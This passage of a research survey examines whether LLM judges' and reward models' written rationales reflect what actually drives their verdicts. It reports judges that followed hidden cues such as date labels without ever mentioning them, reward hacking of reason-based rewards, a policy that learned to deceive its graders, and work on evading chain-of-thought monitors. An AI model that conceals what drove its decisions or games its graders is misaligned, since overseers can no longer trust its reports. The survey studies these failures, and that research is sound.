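*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) includes two judgments by Qwen3-8B on the same pair of responses. The prompt asks how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² meters. Response A correctly answers about 6.62 hours, while Response B makes a unit conversion mistake and answers about five minutes. Both judgments choose A. One rationale points out the conversion mistake. The other calls the five-minute answer factually correct and prefers A partly because A uses the usual rounded value for the speed of light.

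The second rationale gets the physics wrong, but it could still be faithful. Perhaps the judge overlooked the mistake and chose A for the reason it gave. Or perhaps its internal state favored A before it wrote anything, and neither rationale states the real basis. Wang and colleagues, who proposed rationale consistency, suspect that judges' reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing the verdict. Experiments can test this better than reading the text can, though only up to a point, and they show that prompted judges often leave out things that influenced their verdicts. Few such experiments have been done on reward models trained to reason.

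### Influencing a verdict and reporting its causes

A rationale can influence a verdict and still omit other factors that influenced it. Suppose response A is labeled as dating from 2025 and response B from 1950. The judge leans toward A because of the date, writes a paragraph praising A's clarity, and chooses A. The paragraph may well have strengthened the preference, but it leaves out the date. Conversely, a rationale written after the verdict has no influence on it but might still list its causes correctly.

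An experiment can separate the label's direct effect on the verdict from its effect through the rationale. Suppose the judge picks A 50% of the time without labels and 80% of the time with them. The experimenter then shows the judge the labels together with the rationales it wrote without them, and asks only for the verdict. If the judge now picks A 60% of the time, roughly 10 of the 30 percentage points bypass the rationale and the other 20 pass through it. Even if all 30 points passed through the rationale, so that the text fully controlled the verdict, the text might never mention a date.

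Even when a reward model gives good verdicts and convincing reasons, the reasons may not be the real basis of the verdicts. Wang (2026) argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model of human decisions can predict people's choices and attach plausible reasons to them without explaining why people made those choices. One could build a reward model like that by having a scalar model pick the response and a separate language model write the justification.

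### Ways to test a rationale

The available tests change different things, and each leaves something open.

| Test | Expected result if the rationale is faithful | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant cue | The verdict stays the same, or the rationale mentions the cue | Whether the other stated reasons mattered |
| Cut the rationale short | The verdict changes when important reasoning is missing | Whether the full text leaves out other causes |
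| Corrupt or swap the rationale | The verdict follows the new text | The same |
| Edit the decisive fact | The rationale and the verdict both change | Whether the verdict changed because of the rationale |
| Examine internal activity | The verdict is still open when the rationale begins | Which of the stated reasons counted |

Most of these tests come from research on *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Lanham and colleagues introduced several of them in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), including one in which the model must answer before its reasoning is complete. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), they found signs of unfaithful reasoning, especially in larger models.

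A judge that ignores a mistake planted in its rationale is robust but also unfaithful. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that when a model gives the right answer despite such a mistake, it is perhaps doing what we want, but it still counts as unfaithful because the answer didn't follow from the written reasoning.

An answer that stays the same with and without reasoning is also ambiguous, though researchers often take it as a sign of post hoc reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found unchanged answers mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer and reasoning that misreports its cause therefore seem to be separate problems.

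A researcher can train a small classifier to predict the verdict from the model's internal state just before the rationale begins. Accurate predictions suggest that the model has already chosen its verdict, but they don't prove it, since anyone could predict a competent judge's verdict on an easy pair. The evidence is stronger if steering the internal state toward the other answer also changes the final verdict. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* uses both techniques to study answers that a language model chooses before it reasons.

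### Cues that the reasons leave out

The cue test has been used the longest. Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that hidden cues can bias a model toward an answer while its reasoning justifies that answer on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on newer reasoning models by putting hints to the answer in the prompt. The models often followed the hints but seldom mentioned them. These models reasoned before answering, so putting the reasons first doesn't ensure that a model states everything that influenced its answer.

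Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the test to LLM judges. They attached labels about who wrote each text, or when, to 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. When the first answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, GPT-4o chose the first 72% of the time. When the dates were swapped, that fell to 42%. GPT-4o also favored answers labeled as an expert's over those labeled as from an unknown source, with a shift of 18 points. In every condition, the reasons that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, and never mentioned a label.

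A follow-up with six judges, by Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, found some exceptions. For five of the judges, the table shows how far swapping the dates shifted the choices, in percentage points, and what percentage of the reasons mentioned the date. (GPT-4o's shifts match those in the earlier paper, so they may not be an independent replication.)

| Judge | Factual answers, shift | Date mentioned | Stories, shift | Date mentioned |
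|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 37 | 46 | 31 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 235B | 32 | 57 | 29 | 5 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 37 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on stories without once mentioning the date.

A zero in the table means that something changed the verdicts but none of the reasons mentioned it. Qwen's 57% is harder to interpret because it covers all of its reasons, including those for verdicts that the date didn't affect. Some of the mentions may therefore have nothing to do with the verdict, while some of the affected verdicts may go unexplained. Mentioning the date also didn't make the judges less susceptible to it, as Qwen and Gemma shifted about as much as GPT-4o and Llama did. When Qwen and Gemma judged stories, they almost never mentioned the date, though it still affected their choices.

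In both papers the judge had to output its choice first and a short reason second. The reason could not have influenced the choice, so the experiments test only whether a judge reports afterward what caused its choice. A reasoning reward model writes its reasoning before it gives a verdict.

### Five judges and a misleading label

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, varied both the labels and the procedure by which the judge reached its verdict. They had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Zephyr) compare two summaries of the same document. In most experiments, one language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases with the same content. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92. Any strong preference between such summaries must come from something other than their content.

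The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

- no labels;
- "true" labels, which attributed summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to a traditional program that extracts sentences (a loose use of "true", given that a language model wrote both);
- the same labels the wrong way round;
- placebo labels, which looked credible but carried no information;
- the reversed labels first, and then, after the verdict, the true ones.

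They also followed three procedures. In the direct one, the judge gave a verdict with a brief explanation. In the second, its instructions told it to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, which Tapwal and colleagues call Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations as evidence. It could not change the notes afterward, and it had to score the summaries from the notes alone. The ranges below cover the five judges, in percent:

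| Procedure | Ties without labels | Ties with true labels | Verdicts that changed after the reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 76–85 |
| Criterion by criterion | 71–84 | 8–22 | 76–82 |
| Evidence fixed first | 82–94 | 83–93 | 5–22 |

Without labels, the criterion-by-criterion judges correctly called most pairs ties, but most of those ties disappeared when labels were added. The judges that had to commit to their evidence first kept calling ties as if there were no labels, and they rarely changed a verdict when shown the true labels. Labels have less influence on a judge that must commit to evidence before stating a preference.

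The reveal result is less clear than it looks, however. According to the published counts, Mistral's direct procedure chose summary 1 in all 1,000 pairs under both the true and the reversed labels, so swapping the labels made no difference. Yet 76% of its verdicts reportedly changed when the true labels replaced the reversed ones, and the paper doesn't reconcile these figures. The judge may have switched because the correction implied that its first answer was wrong.

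The criterion-by-criterion judges raise a similar doubt. Gemma chose summary 1 in 680 pairs under the true labels and in 683 under the reversed ones. Labels of some kind clearly disturbed its judgment, since it had chosen summary 1 only 97 times without them, but their meaning seems to have mattered little. (Some of the paper's derived figures for reversed labels don't match its own counts, so the results for true labels are safer to rely on.)

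### A ratio that hides the size of the effect

Tapwal and colleagues summarize each judge's susceptibility with an anchoring ratio. They compare its verdicts with and without labels and note how much the share of each possible verdict grew. If *F* is the growth in verdicts for the summary that the label favors, *O* the growth in verdicts for the other summary, and *T* the growth in ties, with any decrease counting as zero, then

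$$\text{anchoring ratio}=\frac{F}{F+O+T}$$

The ratio measures the direction of the shift in verdicts but not its size. Under the direct procedure, true labels raised Qwen's choices of summary 1 from 460 to 750 out of 1,000, and no other verdict became more common, so the ratio is 0.290/0.290, or 1.0. When Qwen fixed its evidence first, choices of summary 1 rose from 58 to 68 and choices of summary 2 from 57 to 60, so the ratio is 0.010/(0.010 + 0.003), or 0.77. The two ratios are fairly close, even though the labels shifted 29% of the verdicts under the direct procedure and about 1% when the evidence was fixed first. A judge that gave the favored summary one extra verdict, with no other increase, would also score 1.0.

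This matters for the paper's most surprising result. In a further experiment, Tapwal and colleagues padded one of the summaries with redundant text:

| Procedure | Anchoring ratio | Shift toward the longer summary, in points | Rationales that echoed the cue, in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.35–0.70 | 4–11 | 30–55 |
| Criterion by criterion | 0.90–0.97 | 9–14 | 48–70 |
| Evidence fixed first | 0.00–0.18 | 0–2 | 15–26 |

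The models were easier to sway when they judged criterion by criterion than when they gave a direct verdict. The difference is large when measured by the ratio but modest when measured by the share of verdicts that moved, where the ranges overlap. Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone gave similar figures, with shifts of 4 to 11 points for the direct procedure, 8 to 14 for the criterion-by-criterion one and 0 to 2 when the evidence came first. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency give an assertive tone more chances to earn credit. A completeness criterion could do the same for padding.

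Only the procedure with locked notes certainly put text ahead of the verdict, and under it the judge resisted the cues. The printed criterion-by-criterion prompt asks for the verdict first and the explanation second, just as the direct prompt does, so the judge may not have written down any of its evaluation before giving the verdict. The results therefore don't show that reasoning before a verdict makes a judge more susceptible to the cues.

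The labels also affected the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. In these cases, about 43% of Mistral's explanations leaned toward the wording that the label suggested, compared with 25 to 35% of Llama's and 10% or less for each of the other three judges. These percentages are rough because they come from an automatic comparison of word meanings.

Two control experiments show how narrow the effect is. When both summaries were the same text, the judges called a tie in at least 97.6% of cases, whatever the labels. When a language model's summary was compared with a real extract from a traditional program, the judges chose the language model's at least 97% of the time. Labels swayed the judges when the summaries differed slightly and neither was clearly better.

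The experiments cover one task and include no trained reward models, and the paper reports neither confidence intervals nor repeated runs. Tapwal and colleagues treat indifference to cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation. A judge could ignore every label and still give reasons unrelated to its choice.

### Which sentences carry the verdict?

A more direct method measures what each step of the reasoning contributes. Du and colleagues stop a model before and after each step, have it finish its answer 50 times from each point, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. They take the difference between the two counts as the step's importance.

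The same could be done with the ocean prompt, where the judge writes that the user asked for two species and B names three. Suppose, for illustration, that 75% of continuations end in a verdict for response A before that sentence and 98% do after it. The sentence then raises the share by 23 percentage points. If the share had stayed at 98% throughout, no sentence in the rationale would have made a measurable difference.

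Steps that look alike can differ greatly by this measure. On a geometry problem, one model wrote two similar sentences saying it might have made an error. The first had no effect, but the second led it to a wrong sign in a point's position and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. Steps that mattered were rare, making up about 2% of the total for the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off.

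Du and colleagues then asked whether other language models could find the important steps by reading the text. Models trained for the task scored about 0.3 when the final answer was wrong and at most 0.1 when it was right. Chance is about 0.02 on this scale, and sampling noise limits even a perfect judge to around 0.6. So even trained models mostly can't identify the important steps in a successful solution, and somebody auditing a reward model's rationales probably faces the same difficulty.

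Another experiment by Du and colleagues comes closer to preference judgments. Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode on, read 100 accounts of personal conflicts and decided whether the writer was in the wrong. At least one reasoning step mattered in 58% of its responses. When the researchers added a cue suggesting that the writer was not in the wrong, the model's agreement with that view rose from 37% to 95%, and the share of responses with a step that mattered fell to 15%. The cue had mostly settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a sentence that openly mentioned the cue would usually not have changed the answer.

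### When the verdict needs the reasoning

Defenders of written reasoning reasonably reply that in many of these experiments the model could answer without reasoning, so it is no surprise that what it wrote didn't affect the answer. If a task is too hard to do in one step, the model has to work through it in writing, and what it writes must affect the answer. Emmons and colleagues make this kind of argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). In Du and colleagues' summary of it, reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well.

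Du and colleagues' results fit this argument. Nearly every response to the hard competition problems of the AIME contained at least one step that mattered. The proportion was lower on easier sets such as GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. The answer changed for 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sentences on GSM8K, and for 1.4% of Grok-4's sentences when it classified film reviews as positive or negative. The models differ as well as the tasks, so the gap isn't purely due to the task, and the paper puts more weight on how each model was trained to reason.

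Resampling can understate how much a model needs a step. Du and colleagues give the example of a logical expression that a strong model always evaluates correctly. Each intermediate result is indispensable, but if the model starts again just before one, it works out the same result and reaches the same answer, so the step scores zero. A flat line can therefore mean either that the model had already decided or that it still needed to reason but would always reach the same answer. Deleting or corrupting the step would distinguish the two.

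This argument gives more reason to trust rationales about math and code, where the judge has to calculate something, than rationales about chat. Reasoning improved Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow model a great deal on math but very little on chat and safety, so the model could make most chat and safety judgments about as well without a rationale. Users would most like to know the reasons for these judgments, since they have no calculation to check the reasons against.

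If a judge needs to write out its reasoning to reach a verdict, that reasoning must influence the verdict, but it may leave out other influences. For example, a judge may have to work through a proof to find the error and still be more inclined to look for errors in the response that came second.

### Tests on models trained to judge

Fast-Slow provides some evidence that a trained reward model's reasoning affects its verdicts. On JudgeBench, the model's verdicts with and without a rationale differed in about 44% of cases, counting both corrections and new errors. Some of these differences are due to chance, since a second rationale might also have led to a different verdict. But fewer verdicts would have changed if the rationale only justified a decision that was already fixed.

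Sun and colleagues tested whether the rationale responds to the evidence. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges, based on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to prefer rationales with accurate claims that cover the main issues and support the verdict. Then they took 1,000 pairs and made a small edit to one response so that an important issue changed, and checked whether the rationale changed its assessment of that issue. These are the rates before and after the improvement that they attribute to their method, in percent:

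| Base model | Rationale updated | Rationale repeated an outdated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 64.5 → 88.9 | 34.0 → 11.1 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 87.2 → 93.4 | 30.5 → 7.3 |

Qwen's initial rates add up to more than 100%, so some rationales must have contained both an updated assessment and the outdated claim. The substantial improvement shows that the trained judges' rationales describe the responses more accurately. But the test doesn't measure whether the verdict changed, and a separate writer attached to a scalar model could pass it by reading the edited response carefully. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish that the rationales reflect the model's hidden decision process.

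Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, tested models that predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases. These are not reward models, but they also write reasons before deciding and are trained similarly to reasoning reward models. Collaborators with legal training edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury. The team then checked whether the predicted charge, sentence or article of law changed as it should. The prediction changed correctly in 43% of cases for the original Qwen2.5-7B, in 61% after the model learned from a teacher's rationales, and in 83% after reinforcement learning that also rewarded consistency between the steps.

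Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning drives the prediction. The edit alone can't show that, because a model without any written reasoning could also respond to the quantity of drugs. A second comparison is better evidence. They retrained the model on rationales that the teacher had written backward from the judgment instead of forward from the facts, kept everything else the same, and the 83% fell to 60%. The teacher knew the right judgment in both versions, so the direction of the reasoning affected how closely the model's decisions followed the facts. Mahan and colleagues' reward model, which lost accuracy on RewardBench after learning from backward rationales, may have had the same problem.

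A single test could combine the two measurements, and it would take fairly little compute on an open reasoning reward model. An experimenter would edit the decisive fact in the response, record the new rationale and verdict, and then show the model the edited response with the old rationale. If the verdict followed the old rationale, the rationale would be controlling it, but if it followed the edit, the model would be judging the response directly rather than relying on the rationale.

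Training a model to pass such tests is harder than running them. A grader that reads a rationale sees only the text, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* points out, so it may reward a fluent justification over a faithful one. That survey cites work by Chua and Evans (2025) in which language models came to prefer unfaithful responses when their reward models scored the whole chain of thought. Models trained only on outcomes did better on one narrow measure, whether a model mentions a cue that influenced it. But outcome-only training is no guarantee either, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes.

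## Do better reasons make a reward model generalize better?

In an example from *R-Align*, a user writes that a presentation went terribly and that they froze in front of everyone. One response is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and the other is a cold paragraph about the amygdala. The judge rightly chooses the sympathetic response but praises the bulleted list in its rationale. If the list decided the verdict, the judge will choose wrongly when only the cold response has bullets.

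The argument for training reward models on their reasons as well as their verdicts is that better reasons should make them generalize better. Models that several teams trained this way in 2026 gave much better reasons and usually somewhat more accurate verdicts on unfamiliar pairs. It is less clear that the better reasons caused the better verdicts.

### Why a right verdict says little about the reasons

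As in the earlier STaR example, if a judge gets half of its pairs right by knowing the answer and guesses on the rest, a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. But if a model solves half of a set of competition problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and guesses on the rest, only about one in a thousand of its correct answers is a lucky guess.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (RM-NLHF), Wang and colleagues measured how often models reach right answers through flawed reasoning. The models solved math problems from MATH-500 and judged preference pairs from the validation set of HelpSteer3, which includes written human critiques. They almost never reached the right answer to a math problem by invalid reasoning. On the preference pairs, however, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's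 and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1.

A grader model extracts the main arguments from the human critique and from the model's, and the model's critique counts as "flawed" if the two sets overlap too little. A critique that makes a different but valid point can therefore be counted as flawed. Still, the measure agreed with 92% of the team's hand labels on 49 critiques. The same grader agreed with only 73% when it judged the critiques without access to the human ones.

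### Scoring a list of reasons

Wang and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen team, who devised the measure of rationale consistency described earlier, also train reward models on it in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. GPT-5 splits the human explanations for each HelpSteer3 pair into points. It keeps specific faults that the annotators' comments support, and drops vague remarks, duplicates and points on which annotators contradict each other. The resulting test set has 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each.

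The model that matches these points to the judge's reasons scores each one from 0 (missing) to 1 (fully expressed). If the scores for four human points are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the consistency is 2/4, or 0.5. The best of 19 recent models reached only about 0.4. The choice of matching model made little difference, since scores from a Qwen model and from DeepSeek-R1 were almost perfectly correlated.

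For training, the team uses a reward that also depends on the order of the reasons. With *H* human reasons, it is

$$R_{\text{reasons}}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k\ \text{matched}}\frac{\text{number of matches among the first } k \text{ reasons}}{k}$$

Suppose people gave four reasons and the model's list matches three of them. If the matches are in first, second and fourth place, the fractions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. They add up to 2.75, and dividing by four gives a reward of 0.69. If the matches are in third, fourth and fifth place, the fractions are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the reward is 0.36. Both lists recover 75% of the human reasons, but training favors the one that puts the matches earlier. Irrelevant reasons after the last match do not lower the reward.

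The team gives this reward only if the verdict is right. When they rewarded the reasons alone, the model gave verdicts inconsistent with its own reasons. A model can evidently learn to write the reasons that people give without basing its verdict on them.

### What happens when only the verdict counts

In several experiments, outcome-only training made the reasons worse while the verdicts improved. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found this in a 4-billion-parameter judge that lists criteria and decides which response is better on each. The table compares its results with those of *R-Align*, which used Gemini 3 Pro both to write or compile reference rationales and to check models' rationales against them. All figures are percentages on HelpSteer3, before and after outcome-only training.

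| Judge | Right verdicts | Measure of the reasons | Change in the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 4B | 72.8 → 74.9 | Agreement with the criteria people used | 30.2 → 27.4 |
| The same | The same | Right decisions on the criteria that matched | 58.6 → 54.3 |
| R-Align, 14B | 74.1 → 75.5 | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons | 40.0 → 46.9 |
| R-Align, 8B | 72.9 → 72.9 | Right verdicts with the wrong reasons | 45.8 → 44.6 |

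The last row is an exception, since the 8B judge's reasons improved slightly, although they got worse on two other benchmarks.

The Qwen team found that outcome-only training lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21. They also had DeepSeek-R1 label the faults in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one response without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% to 62% of reasons, and reasons that concerned only style also became more common. They argue that checking evidence takes effort but adds little to a reward based on a choice between two responses, so training shifts the model toward easier cues that bring nearly as much reward.

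RM-NLHF found a similar loss of detail. Its outcome-only model used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs in its critiques, compared with 4,436 for the model trained on human critiques. It also used words such as "comprehensive" and "clear" more, and words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" less.

These results don't prove that the underlying judgment got worse. The Qwen models can reason at length before they write their list, so a poorer list may just be a poorer summary of that reasoning. Outcome-only training may also preserve careful checking where the verdict depends on it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to label every step of a solution but rewards only its verdict on the whole solution. It argues that if a correct verdict requires tracking whether the steps are valid, this reward will favor rationales that actually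 check them. Preference pairs can often be judged correctly without this kind of checking.

The Qwen team uses "deceptive alignment" to mean right verdicts with wrong reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to avoid being changed, because it is pursuing some other goal. The team's experiments show that a model's verdicts match people's while its stated reasons don't, but they don't test for a hidden goal or an intention to deceive.

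### Rewarding the reasons as well

The Qwen team trained two Qwen3 models on HelpSteer3, once with the verdict reward alone and once with the combined reward, keeping everything else the same. They tested the models on two benchmarks that were not part of the training data (accuracy in percent):

| Model | RM-Bench, verdict only | With reasons | JudgeBench, verdict only | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
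| 14B | 83.6 | 86.7 | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| 30B | 84.9 | 87.1 | 75.7 | 82.0 |

This is the strongest evidence that training on better reasons helps generalization. The 30B model improved in chat (68.7% to 74.9% on RM-Bench), general knowledge (65.6% to 73.4% on JudgeBench) and code. It didn't improve on math in either benchmark, though the 14B model did. By contrast, written reasoning by itself helped Wu and colleagues' Fast-Slow model a great deal with math and hardly at all with chat. Supervising the reasons may therefore be most useful where a judge can't work out the answer and its verdict depends on what people care about.

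The reasons improved much less in a new domain. On HelpSteer3, the combined reward raised rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.37. On 207 pairs of creative writing, annotated by a different group of people, consistency rose only from 0.239 to 0.253. Outcome-only training lowered it to 0.168 on those pairs, so the combined reward's main benefit in the new domain was preventing that decline. One-sided praise fell to 0.05% of reasons, but this is partly to be expected because the reward was based on a list of faults.

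The team then trained one policy with each 30B reward model and tested both policies on Arena Hard v2. On creative writing, the policy trained with the combined-reward model scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the one trained with the outcome-only model. On harder, more technical prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The creative-writing gain is larger than the benchmark's margin of error, but it comes from a single training run per reward model, and a language model did the grading. In the study by Liu and colleagues, whose judges copied rationales from their gold standard, a policy that had learned to deceive its graders scored much higher on the creative-writing part of the same benchmark.

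RM-NLHF rewards a judge's critique if the verdict is right and the main arguments overlap enough with those in a human critique. Most preference data has no human critiques, so RM-NLHF trains a second model to predict this reward and keeps updating it as the judge changes. Rewarding reasons on the pairs with human critiques and only verdicts on the rest worked worse than rewarding only verdicts on every pair.

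The paper reports that its 7B judge averaged 64.8% accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the reward for reasons. But the seven scores it lists for the full method average 63.4%, so the gain is about 1.9 points, not 3.2. Even with better reasons, the 7B judge was less accurate than Skywork-Reward, an 8B scalar model that averaged 68.7%. The 32B version averaged 73.0%, higher than the 71.8% for INF-ORM, a 70B scalar model.

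The difference was larger when the judges chose among several attempts at a coding problem. The underlying model solved 77% of HumanEval+ problems by itself, 75% when the outcome-only judge picked the best of eight attempts, and 86% when the RM-NLHF judge did. On math problems, the two judges were less than two points apart.

A judge can hack a reward for reasons. When the team rewarded only the share of human points that the judge recovered, it learned to write far too many criticisms. When the reward also penalized irrelevant criticisms, the judge eventually learned to repeat the same one, and the team had to tell the grader to check for repetition.

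### Checking reasons without a human reference

Sun and colleagues' *Judging the Justification* scores rationales without comparing them with a reference explanation, because a reason can be sound even if no annotator thought of it. Its method, DeCert, combines three scores by taking the cube root of their product, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

*Soundness* measures whether the evidence supports each claim and whether each conclusion follows from its premises. A conclusion can't score higher than its weakest premise, so even a sensible inference from a claim that scores 0.3 gets at most 0.3.

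*Coverage* measures how many of the important differences between the responses the rationale addresses. A language model lists up to six of these differences without seeing the rationale or its verdict.

*Decision support* measures whether the established points are enough to justify the verdict. For general prompts, correctness and instruction following each have a weight of 0.30, completeness has 0.25 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that response A is better on correctness and instruction following but doesn't mention the other two criteria. DeCert assumes the worst about them, namely that response B wins both:

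$$0.30+0.30-0.25-0.15=0.20$$

The result is positive, so the rationale supports choosing A whatever the truth about completeness and clarity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rationale scores (1 + 0.20)/2, or 0.60. If it had established only correctness, the worst case would be 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40, and the score would be 0.30.

The team sampled eight judgments for each pair, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned two 8B judges on the best judgments, then trained them further with DPO. About 3,000 of the roughly 8,000 DPO examples contrast two judgments that both reach the right verdict but differ in the quality of their reasons. The team trained the comparison judges on examples from the same source, but chose those examples only by verdict. The results below are percentages on the two out-of-distribution benchmarks. On JudgeBench, a verdict counts as correct only if it is right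 in both response orders.

| Base model | RM-Bench, verdict only | DeCert | JudgeBench, verdict only | DeCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 63.3 | 67.0 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 73.5 | 76.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

The gains are similar for both models. Qwen's largest gain on RM-Bench was again in chat, from 73.1% to 77.8%. DeCert also brought the rationales closer to those people wrote, although it never used human rationales in training. The examples that contrast two correct verdicts raised the score on the Qwen team's ranking measure from 0.22 to 0.26. Agreement with human rationales and DeCert's three criteria seem to partly measure the same thing.

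### Better reasons, similar verdicts

Reasons and generalization often don't improve together, as they usually should if better reasons caused better generalization. In their study of a 4B judge with criteria, Chen and colleagues rewarded each decision on a criterion if it matched the decision of a separate model that was given only that criterion and not the final verdict. They also used reference criteria from a much larger model to guide training. Compared with outcome-only training, this raised the share of correct decisions on matched criteria from 54.3% to 65.8%, but accuracy rose only from 83.5% to 85.3% on RewardBench and from 73.2% to 74.0% on RM-Bench.

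*R-Align* rewards a judge only when its verdict is right and its rationale agrees with the reference. On PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, its 14B judge gave the wrong reasons for 27% of its right verdicts, compared with 46% for a judge trained only on outcomes. Both judges had the same accuracy, 65.7%.

*EnGRICH* provides the most direct challenge to the earlier gains. It compares several training methods on a shared pool of 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 have human critiques. One of them rewards rationale consistency, as the Qwen team does, and can use only those 12,000. The figures are average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent:

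| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Rationale consistency | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither of the earlier methods clearly beats outcome-only training. But rationale consistency does roughly as well with a fifth of the pairs, so human reasons may make up for having fewer labels.

EnGRICH gains about three points. It trains a separate model, first on human critiques and then on ordinary preference data, to write a checklist of what a good critique should cover. The judge receives extra reward for covering the checklist correctly. When all its attempts at a pair are wrong, it revises one using the checklist, without being given the right verdict.

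When parts of the method are removed, the quality of the reasons and the accuracy of the verdicts do not always rise and fall together. The averages below are calculated from the published scores for the Gemma judge. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 that came with unreliable critiques.

| Version | Average accuracy | Unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.3 | 17.1 |
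| No revision of failed attempts | 69.3 | 19.9 |
| No bonus for good reasons | 68.2 | 25.8 |
| Bonus and revision only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4 | 22.1 |
| Checklist writer fixed after initial training | 66.7 | 23.0 |

The full method is the most accurate and gives the best reasons. The version without a bonus for good reasons gives the worst ones but is still more accurate than two other versions. The version with a fixed checklist writer gives better reasons than that, yet it is less accurate than ordinary outcome-only training, at 67.4%.

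Better reasons may matter more when the reward model is used to train a policy. *R-Align* compared the benchmark scores of a handful of reward models with the performance of the policies trained on them. The correlation was between 0.22 and 0.38 for verdict accuracy, and between 0.92 and 0.96 for a score that also requires the right reasons. These correlations are fragile because there were so few models and their accuracies differed by only a few points.

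The policies' results on questions with known answers are more informative because they don't depend on another judge. The original policy scored 67.6% on AIME25, a set of competition math problems. This fell to 58.3% after training with the 8B outcome-only judge and to 64.2% after training with the 8B R-Align judge. The R-Align policy also did better on coding, but worse on IFBench, which tests whether responses follow precise instructions (26.9% against 30.3%). On the whole, training with the judge that had better reasons did less damage to skills the training wasn't meant to change.

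### What else could explain the gains?

A judge's reasons can match human reasons without being faithful, since the judge could list every fault that people noticed and still leave out a cue that swayed it. Training on reasons may improve both the verdict and the rationale without making the verdict depend on the rationale.

Better reasons could help by giving the model more information to learn from. A preference label carries at most one bit, while four human reasons also identify specific faults, such as the missing product name and the broken length limit. A model that learns to predict these points learns what people look for, which could improve its verdicts even if it stopped writing reasons. In several experiments, the extra information came from a stronger model. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled the references for R-Align, a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the reference criteria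 for Chen and colleagues, and GPT-4o supplied some of DeCert's training judgments.

Rewarding reasons also lets GRPO learn from pairs on which every sampled verdict is right, which outcome-only training can't do. Under the Qwen team's reward, a right verdict that scores 0.69 for its reasons has an advantage over a right verdict that scores 0.36. DeCert's 3,000 contrasts between right verdicts also provide this extra training signal. Some of the gain may come from the extra signal, regardless of how good the reasons are.

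To help separate these explanations, one could train two judges with the same data and rewards, one that writes the human reasons before its verdict and one that writes them after. Reasons written after the verdict can't influence it, but the model would still learn from them in training. If both judges improved equally on unfamiliar pairs, the benefit would come from the richer supervision. If the judge that writes its reasons first improved more, that would be good evidence that better reasons lead to better verdicts. None of the comparisons above includes this test.
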